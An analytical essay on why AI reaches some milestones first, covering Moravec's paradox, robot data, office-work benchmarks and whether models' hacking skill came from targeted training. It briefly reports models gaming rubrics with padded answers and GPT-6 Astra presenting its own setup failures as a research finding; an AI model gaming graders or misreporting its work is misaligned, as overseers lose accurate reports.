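The human genome is too small to encode our skills directly. Storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while Erdil puts the genome at around 400 megabytes. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's structure and the way it learns. These improvements should be greatest for old skills that strongly affected survival and reproduction, such as seeing and grasping. Basic communication is also old, but Erdil thinks it was under little selection pressure for most of that time, because a gifted communicator gains little when nobody else communicates well.

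This also explains why the paradox is surprising. We judge a task to be easy when people differ little at it, and natural selection has made nearly everyone good at walking and picking things up. Erdil therefore proposes forecasting that AI should automate a task earlier when there is a bigger gap between average and outstanding people who have trained for the same time. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate mathematics, software engineering and digital art before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

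Events in the two years since then have mostly matched Erdil's predictions. His rule is useful for judging difficulty because it relies on differences between people, which anyone can measure before a machine succeeds. But AI companies were also concentrating on mathematics and code, so an explanation based on effort predicts much the same order. Erdil also partly infers from AI's poor performance at some tasks that evolution found better designs for those tasks, which brings back some of the circularity.

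Household robots offer another way to test Erdil's view. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, and Index now grows by that many hours every day. If a model trained on many childhoods' worth of film still can't reliably put away toys, Erdil's idea that humans have a superior algorithm looks like a good explanation. But an hour of film isn't equivalent to an hour of childhood, because the child learned with its own hands and could feel what it touched.

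### Narayanan's reply

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. The result would depend on the tasks chosen, and he thinks believers in the paradox consider only tasks that AI researchers find interesting.

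Thousands of tasks, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and programmers automate them without anyone noticing. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. They are drawn to tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing football, because people have proved that these are possible. Tasks that are easy for machines but hard for people, such as searching the web, attract investment because they are useful.

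Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks in each of the four groups, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines have a correlation of zero. If researchers discuss every task in the two interesting groups but only 50 in each of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is

(50 × 50 − 1,000 × 1,000) / (1,050 × 1,050) ≈ −0.90.

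Among the tasks AI researchers choose to work on, those that are hard for humans almost always appear easy for AI, and vice versa, although no such relationship exists across all tasks. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes what the AI community considers worth working on and cannot be used to predict what will be hard next.

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation for Moravec's paradox. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks by following formal rules and worked only in narrow, closed settings. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox also consider hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that machines can't learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without the older abilities that underlie it. The limits may instead come from a lack of feedback and knowledge. A chess program can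 learn from millions of games with clear results, but nobody can instantly grade millions of legal arguments.

Narayanan thinks the paradox does practical harm by making superhuman reasoning seem imminent and by making people complacent about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until around 2012, when deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition and people stopped citing vision. Most of the scientific ideas had existed before Moravec's book, but researchers had to wait for graphics processors powerful enough to apply them. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time. Narayanan would rather society prepared for technologies already on their way, since even a breakthrough takes years to spread.

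### How well the reply holds up

The selection argument works well against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, but less well against Moravec's original claim, which compared particular abilities. Computers played good checkers decades before they could recognise a cat, and adding tic-tac-toe and stock-price prediction to the chart doesn't change that. Researchers' choices also can't explain why household robots remained poor while people were working on them.

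One of Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for both humans and AI has become less secure. He cites thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete, and says there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will be hard for AI forever. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. The best known, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that the time needed by any method grows exponentially, and is at least 2 to the power *cn* for some fixed positive number *c*.

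OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If the exponent grew like the square root of *n*, for example, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical.

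Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December. Narayanan's "forever" therefore depends on an unproved conjecture, and a stronger, related conjecture was just disproved. This barely weakens his main argument, because stock prices and hit songs would still be hard for both humans and AI. But it shows that a task can stop being hard for both, since AI found the algorithm that disproved the stronger conjecture after human researchers had failed for decades to find one.

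His other premise is that open-ended reasoning remains unsolved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that harder to maintain for scientific research in general, since nobody had an answer key or a list of useful methods. But a computer could check every step of the finished proof, which fits Narayanan's suggestion that feedback limits progress. No program can check a legal argument that way. His distinction between open and closed domains is easiest to defend if "closed" means that someone can check the answer, which makes it similar to Wei's verifier's law.

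The vision example supports both sides. It shows that tasks Moravec listed as hard can become feasible, which is a good reason not to assume that robots will stay clumsy. But vision came decades after checkers, and Narayanan's own explanation is that it needed much more computing power than anyone had in 1988. That is a form of intrinsic difficulty, and it fits Moravec's view that perception takes enormous amounts of computation and formal reasoning very little.

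### Telling a lack of data from difficulty

Figure's ablation test of Helix 2.5 comes closest to an answer because it compared two versions that differed only in whether they were pretrained on Index. Both had the same design, training on the three chores and test conditions. Pretraining raised the success rate from 8 to 56 percent, so a shortage of data was clearly limiting the robot's performance. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, which suggests that much of the benefit came from watching people do other things. Still, 1.9 percent of one day's recording at the present rate is more than 900 hours.

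Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and their errors in predicting the next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. A similar curve for completed chores would better show how quickly more data helps. Helix 2.5 failed in 44 percent of its trials. If each doubling of the data halved the failure rate, getting it down to 1 percent would take about 44 times as much data, which money could plausibly buy. If halving the failure rate took ten times as much data, the same improvement would take nearly 300,000 times as much. The first result would mean that robots had mainly lacked data, and the second that the task is hard for present methods regardless of spending.

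Having a person control a robot can show whether its hardware is the problem. If an expert operator can do a chore through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the remaining failures must come from the model. Ai and colleagues ran a version of this test with a large industrial robot that neither their model nor their ten operators had used to fold a shirt. The operators succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts and the model in 80 percent. At least on a first try, the model was no longer what limited performance. Repeating the comparison after the operators had practised would show how much room the hardware leaves for improvement.

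General-purpose models are a further test, since they have seen little robot data. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT Astra direct a humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. Astra chose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away old milk cartons. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite other work in which Astra beat the leading specialised robot models at handling objects. If such results hold up across many homes, some of the difficulty attributed to a shortage of robot data came from a lack of general understanding, and work on language models also contributed to progress on household robots.

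## Professional office work

AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably do ordinary office work to a professional standard, even though office work could probably earn AI developers more than any other domain. Accountants, lawyers, analysts and designers earn a large share of the wages in rich countries. They do much of their work on a computer, so a model can help without a robot body, and mistakes are rarely fatal. If incentives alone set the order of AI milestones, office work should have come near the front.

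### What developers have spent

By 2025 the leading developers were buying practice material for office work on a large scale. In September of that year, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, some of them presumably for coding. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, compared with the 22,000 problems in NVIDIA's archive of contest problems.

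Developers also pay for expertise. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A hundred of them working full time would cost about $30 million a year, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

Specialist firms have emerged to supply this kind of material. One of them, Surge AI, sells training data and expert labour. Its *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of professional tax work that it built with 50 simulated clients and 1,789 files. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, for which 14 data companies produced 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design.

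The developers' marketing clearly shows their commercial aim. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. It reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent, taking about 75 minutes.

A large total wage bill doesn't make every office task an attractive target, though. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that profit most from the strongest models, and it deliberately leaves government, real estate and insurance out of its test. Toner notes that coding was already a lucrative use of language models and that AI companies had plenty of programmers who understood it. So even if incentives alone set the order, we should expect software to come before most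 other office work. Finance and law are a fairer test because customers there can pay just as well.

### Rubrics and model judges

Office work has no equivalent of the hidden tests in a programming contest. Surge AI gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the break requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she will lose it if she sells after about the end of August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about that deadline, and the agent didn't mention it.

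One way to grade such an answer is with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. An expert writes the list, and a language model reads the answer and decides which items it satisfies. The reward used in training can then be

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the answer satisfies item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that item. If the rubric for Anna's question has ten equally weighted items and the agent misses only the deadline, it earns 0.9. The expert can give the deadline more weight, but only after thinking of it. And if every attempt leaves the deadline out, that item lowers all the scores equally, so training has no better attempt to strengthen.

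A model can also exploit a rubric. If longer answers satisfy more items by accident, training will favour memos that mention every rule that might apply, even though a client would prefer a short memo that gets the important rule right.

Developers can ask a model to judge the work without a rubric. Toner says this approach is flexible, because a language model can evaluate almost anything, but that nothing guarantees its verdict will reflect real quality. A judge doesn't have to be able to do the work. Toner, for example, can tell a professional logo from an amateur one without being able to design either. Researchers are still studying how best to build such a judge, and RAND tested five methods, including a single rubric and a separate judgement on each criterion.

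The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measured how far one of these judges could be trusted. It helps run the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people decide whether a client would accept the results. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opens the AI's work and a human professional's in real applications and compares them. The developers set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four older models, as human evaluators had, and then tested it on two newer models.

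| Model | Human evaluators accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge recognised every acceptable project, people had rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted and at least 56 percent of the Opus 4.8 projects. A developer who used this judge for training would therefore mostly reward work that people had rejected.

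One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how that can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice the mismatch, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

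The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but this doesn't show that it is accurate enough for reinforcement learning. A model's overall score averages out the judge's errors over many projects, whereas reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual attempts at the same project.

Human graders would be more accurate, but they are slow and expensive. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, and professionals paid $150 an hour spend half an hour grading each attempt. Grading them all would take 320,000 hours, or about 160 working years, and cost $48 million. A large developer could pay for that once or twice, but not after every change to the model.

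### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI dealt with the grading problem by giving models its own staff's work and marking the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. Each got one attempt per task and no human help.

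*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, each satisfying 65 percent of the rubric items on average. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. If an employee had submitted any of the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

In the second round, on 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

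A model can average 82 percent without completing any task because one miss fails the whole task, as in Figure's trials with scattered toys. If a task has 20 rubric items and a model has an independent 82 percent chance of satisfying each, it satisfies all 20 about 2 percent of the time. Real items are not independent, and the hardest ones probably account for most of the failures, which makes the remaining 18 points harder to gain than the first 82.

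Some of the mistakes were failures of judgement that a test suite wouldn't catch. In an October pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. Hong found in November that models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem if they are used as judges.

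Epoch AI's staff study AI, so their tasks are hardly typical of office work, and 11 tasks is a small sample. The selection also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. "None on any task" therefore applies to the work that Epoch still had people doing.

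### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two tests of paid work seem to contradict each other. By February 2026, experts rated the best model's work on OpenAI's GDPval as good as or better than a professional's in about three-quarters of tasks, while the best model on the Remote Labor Index scored about 4 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor.

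| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts in 44 occupations | 480, devised by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | 240 past projects from the freelance site Upwork |
| Usual output | Text and Office files | A written answer | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
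| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | A model checks a rubric | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Grading can't account for much of the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because in both, experts judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest.

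The kind of output matters more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which are close to what language models learned in pretraining. The Remote Labor Index was limited to projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so many of them are animations and product designs. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Agents also had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the test's Linux computers.

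Neither percentage is a good estimate of how much office work AI can do. The Remote Labor Index is weak evidence about accountants because it includes tasks they seldom do, such as modeling a ring. GDPval provides complete instructions and the right files for each task, so it leaves out much of what makes office work awkward, such as asking clients what they meant or finding the current version of a document. Brand and Burnham therefore expect a perfect score on any of the three tests to mean that people will delegate and check more work, rather than that whole jobs will disappear.

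Scores also depend heavily on where the designers set the pass mark. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager could use the work without editing it, and by late 2025 models reached that grade in about 65 percent of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50 percent. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best results on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, but fully solved only 3 percent of the tasks.

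### Four reasons for the lag

Which office tasks models do well probably depends more on how easily the results can be verified than on anything else. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Wei's verifier's law predicts this split, but so does an explanation based on training effort, since developers had trained their models most heavily on code.

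Checking the work also gets harder as models improve. In AA-Briefcase, weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, failures anyone can see. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. The Center for AI Safety's judge likewise worked on the older models but failed on the newer ones. Contest programming doesn't have this problem, because hidden tests catch subtle bugs as easily as obvious ones.

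Missing context is a separate obstacle. Much of what an employee knows is never written down, such as which client dislikes long emails or which figures the finance director distrusts, so developers can't include it in pretraining. Even written context seems to cause trouble. Scores are low on APEX-Agents, where agents must find the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, although the tasks were also revised to make them harder for models. But missing context can't be the main reason for failure on the Remote Labor Index, which supplies everything the freelancer needed.

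Task length seems to matter less than people often assume. On the Remote Labor Index, models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The best models can also work through a simulated day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. But training on longer tasks takes more computing, because a model that works for 40 minutes before it receives a score learns much less from an hour of computing than one that solves a contest problem every few minutes.

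The late start of the training effort is the reason that best supports the incentives explanation. Companies had no equivalent of the contest archives and had to build simulated offices from scratch. But the financial reward was just as large in 2022, and early models could hardly operate a spreadsheet, so developers probably started late partly because the work was too hard for those models. No developer appears to have published a comparison of one model with and without its office training, so we can't tell how much the later spending has improved the models.

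### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sees the spending as evidence of a deeper weakness in the models. In the December 2025 essay that describes the supply chain for training environments, he points out that people learn software on the job, from a little instruction and their own mistakes, rather than rehearsing every program they might use before they start. He argues that developers would be wasting money on teaching models Excel in advance if models were about to learn that way, so if the money is well spent, such models must still be some way off.

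Patel illustrates this with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a microscope slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told the biologist that this was a standard image-recognition problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses the point, because employers value people for their ability to pick up hundreds of such small skills, many specific to one laboratory or firm, without anyone building a training program for each.

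Epoch AI has since directly tested whether models learn from experience, as new employees must, by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they improved. The models took their own notes but tried only a small share of the possible strategies, and they struggled even with a detailed strategy guide.

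The best reply to Patel is that slow learning matters less when every copy of a model shares the result, whereas human workers each have to learn the job separately. Suppose it costs $50 million to teach a model the routine work of an accountant. That is far more than it costs to educate one person, but if a million customers use the model, it comes to $50 each. On this view, training models for one occupation at a time can automate a great deal of work without any breakthrough in learning.

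Toner's own guess is a milder version of the same reply. She expects automatic grading to spread to some further domains, and training there to generalise well enough that developers need only small, hand-made sets of hundreds or thousands of examples for many other tasks. She is unsure whether one set would cover a role as broad as personal assistant, or whether booking flights and scheduling meetings would each need their own.

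Shared training works best for skills that many employers need, such as building a financial model. It helps little with the knowledge Patel has in mind, which exists in only one office and changes every month. His argument seems right about how present models learn, and it is a good reason to expect whole jobs to take longer to automate than individual tasks. It is a much weaker reason to expect standard tasks to remain unautomated, since developers can afford to train models for the most valuable ones.

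### How fast models are improving

Scores on office tasks are low but rising fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test of 240 projects in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5 percent, or six projects, to a standard a client would accept. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects. Epoch AI's results have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI, and it failed all three. If the two later rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November.

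Better models account for only part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. At first, agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Brand and Burnham note, however, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even though it already had an extended time limit and more software, so most of the later gain probably came from the models.

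The success rate can't keep multiplying by six because it can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio of successes to failures is a better basis for projection. That ratio rose about sevenfold, from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 5.3. Another rise of the same size would take the success rate to about 58 percent by early 2027. This projection rests on only two data points, and the remaining projects may be harder, but progress this fast shows that the domain is lagging rather than stalled.

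The commercial value of these gains has so far lagged behind the scores. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 used the full budget on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $950, while the original clients paid an average of $600. Someone would also have to separate the acceptable work from the other 84 percent. At a 50 percent success rate, the same budget would produce acceptable projects for $300 each.

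## Hacking ability and the dispute over whether it was trained

Computer security may be the reverse of office work, with ability rising quickly although developers had aimed little effort at it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic attributed the model's skill to general progress. A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on security tasks, much as other developers had trained theirs on contest problems.

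### How large the jump was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to get past the defences of a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

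The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

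Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview's jump was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four.

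Most of the benchmarks in the index measure whether a model can exploit a flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

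### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in hacking skills, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company as saying the skills emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

The word "explicitly" leaves room for incidental training in security. A model that learns from the web will read a good deal about computer security, and it might also practise on some security tasks within a large collection of coding tasks, without anyone having set out to make it a good hacker. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. Neither Anthropic's wording nor its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, establishes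 this. The report describes the training data as public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with no breakdown by subject.

The report does support the claim that progress was broad. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security, into an index of general ability. On that index, its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where one divides the two periods. Anthropic credits the speedup to advances by its human researchers, which it won't describe publicly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is also a larger model than Opus, so one would expect it to score above the trend.

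On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work, Mythos Preview scored 82.0 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 percent. The gains and starting levels are almost the same, so on this evidence security skills improved about as fast as ordinary computer skills, as Anthropic's explanation implies.

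Other tests look less favourable to it. Epoch AI suspects that leading models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, which would hide part of the security gain. When Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in Firefox, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a later version of the exercise, though nearly every success used the same two flaws. It still beat the older models after Anthropic removed those flaws.

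### The case for targeted training

The rival explanation is that Anthropic added security environments to its reinforcement learning. It comes from people outside the company, who inferred it from the pattern of scores without inside information. Training a larger model usually produces modest gains on many tasks, whereas a sharp rise in one skill usually follows practice in environments built for that skill. Mythos Preview's gains seem to have been largest in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. Someone who had watched the earlier rise in contest mathematics and programming would suspect targeted training here.

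Security also meets Karpathy's conditions for practice unusually well. Models have plenty of free software to work on, a failed attempt on an isolated copy does no harm, and a program can check whether the model has retrieved the hidden text. By 2026 the best models programmed well enough to succeed occasionally, which such training requires. Anthropic had also been building security tests for years to assess its models' risks, so it could have turned some of those tests into training tasks without much extra work.

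All this makes it likely that such training would have worked, and fairly likely that someone at a large developer would have tried it, but it can't show that Anthropic did.

The inference from a sharp rise is also weaker in security than in most fields, because an attack can fail at any one of many steps, as in Figure's trials with scattered toys. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and general improvements raise a model's reliability at each step from 94.7 to 99 percent. Its chance of completing the task then rises from about 34 to 82 percent. On AISI's simulated network, for example, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, a moderate gain, while complete successes went from none to 3 in 10.

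Deliberate security training has a mixed record elsewhere. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI deliberately trained one of its open models for dangerous tasks, and the model still scored below the general-purpose o3. Microsoft had more success with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it built on decades of its own security data. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, Microsoft's model scored 96 percent on CyberGym, well above Mythos Preview's 83 percent. But Microsoft uses it for the routine 90 percent of the work and passes the hardest 10 percent to GPT-5.4, a general model.

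Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by disclosing how many security tasks its reinforcement learning included and what share of the computing power they used. Security scores taken at intervals during training would also help. A steady climb while the model practised ordinary programming would support Anthropic's explanation, while a jump when security tasks were added would support the rival one. An ablation that left those tasks out would be the best evidence. Anthropic hasn't published one, but six months later a Chinese developer published one for its own model.

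### Moonshot's ablation

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, and didn't want to give everyone record-breaking hacking ability, so it removed security material from the training data and kept the general coding tasks.

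Antipov (2026) explains in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that Moonshot checked the effect of the filtering by comparing the released model with a version trained the same way but without the filtering. Moonshot gave both an in-house test based on real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of an isolated copy of the program. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

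| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |

With the security data, the score rose by 57.2 points. Without it, the score still rose by 47.7 points, or 83 percent as much.

That percentage flatters the general training somewhat, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. Once a model scores 81 percent, no further ingredient can add more than 19 points, however good it is. The security data added only 9.5 points, but in doing so it halved the failure rate, from 19 percent to 9.5. A common remedy is to convert each score *p* to log-odds,

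ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The three scores become −0.695, 1.450 and 2.254. The gain without security data is then 2.145 out of 2.949, or about 73 percent. If we count halvings of the failure rate instead, the share falls to 64 percent. None of these scales is the correct one, but most of the gain came without the security data on all three.

The share also depends on which ingredient one removes. Coding practice and security practice probably teach some of the same things, which would make either look less important when the other is already there. Suppose Moonshot had given K3 the security data without the rest of the new training, and the score had risen to 60 percent. The security data would then have added 26.7 points on its own and 9.5 points on top of everything else. Moonshot reported no such version, so we know from its figures how little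 the model lost without security data, but not how much security data alone would have raised its score.

### How much weight the ablation can bear

The test may be very small. Moonshot also reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent. All four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. The test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks, such as 42, but if it has 21, the whole measured effect of the security data comes from two tasks. If two equally capable models differed on only two tasks, both differences would favour the unfiltered version a quarter of the time by chance. If the released model had solved one task more or one fewer, the 83 percent would have been 92 or 75. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

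A more awkward problem is that the filter left in Moonshot's ordinary debugging tasks, and fixing a fault in a program is hard to separate from recognising that an attacker could use it. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. If the filter missed a lot of relevant material, some of the 47.7 points came from security practice.

Moonshot's other results give some reason to worry about this. On its in-house test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent for K3.1 Pro. It's odd that the coding score rose by about 5 points while the hacking score rose by nearly 48. Small improvements at each step may have added up, as in the 20-step example, and two unrelated tests needn't have comparable scales. But leftover security material would produce the same pattern.

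K3 is a reason not to assume that hacking ability follows automatically from coding ability. British and American government testers ran it on the same simulated network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Yet K3 was strong on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason, based on an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacks, so those outputs would have included a lot of programming and very little security.

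But the released K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, even though Moonshot filtered security examples out of its training data. If a shortage of those examples had been the main thing holding K3 back, K3.1 Pro should have stayed weak. Either general training made up for most of the shortage or the filter let some security examples through, and Moonshot's figures don't show which.

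### Whether Moonshot had trained for it on purpose

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came with broad coding data.

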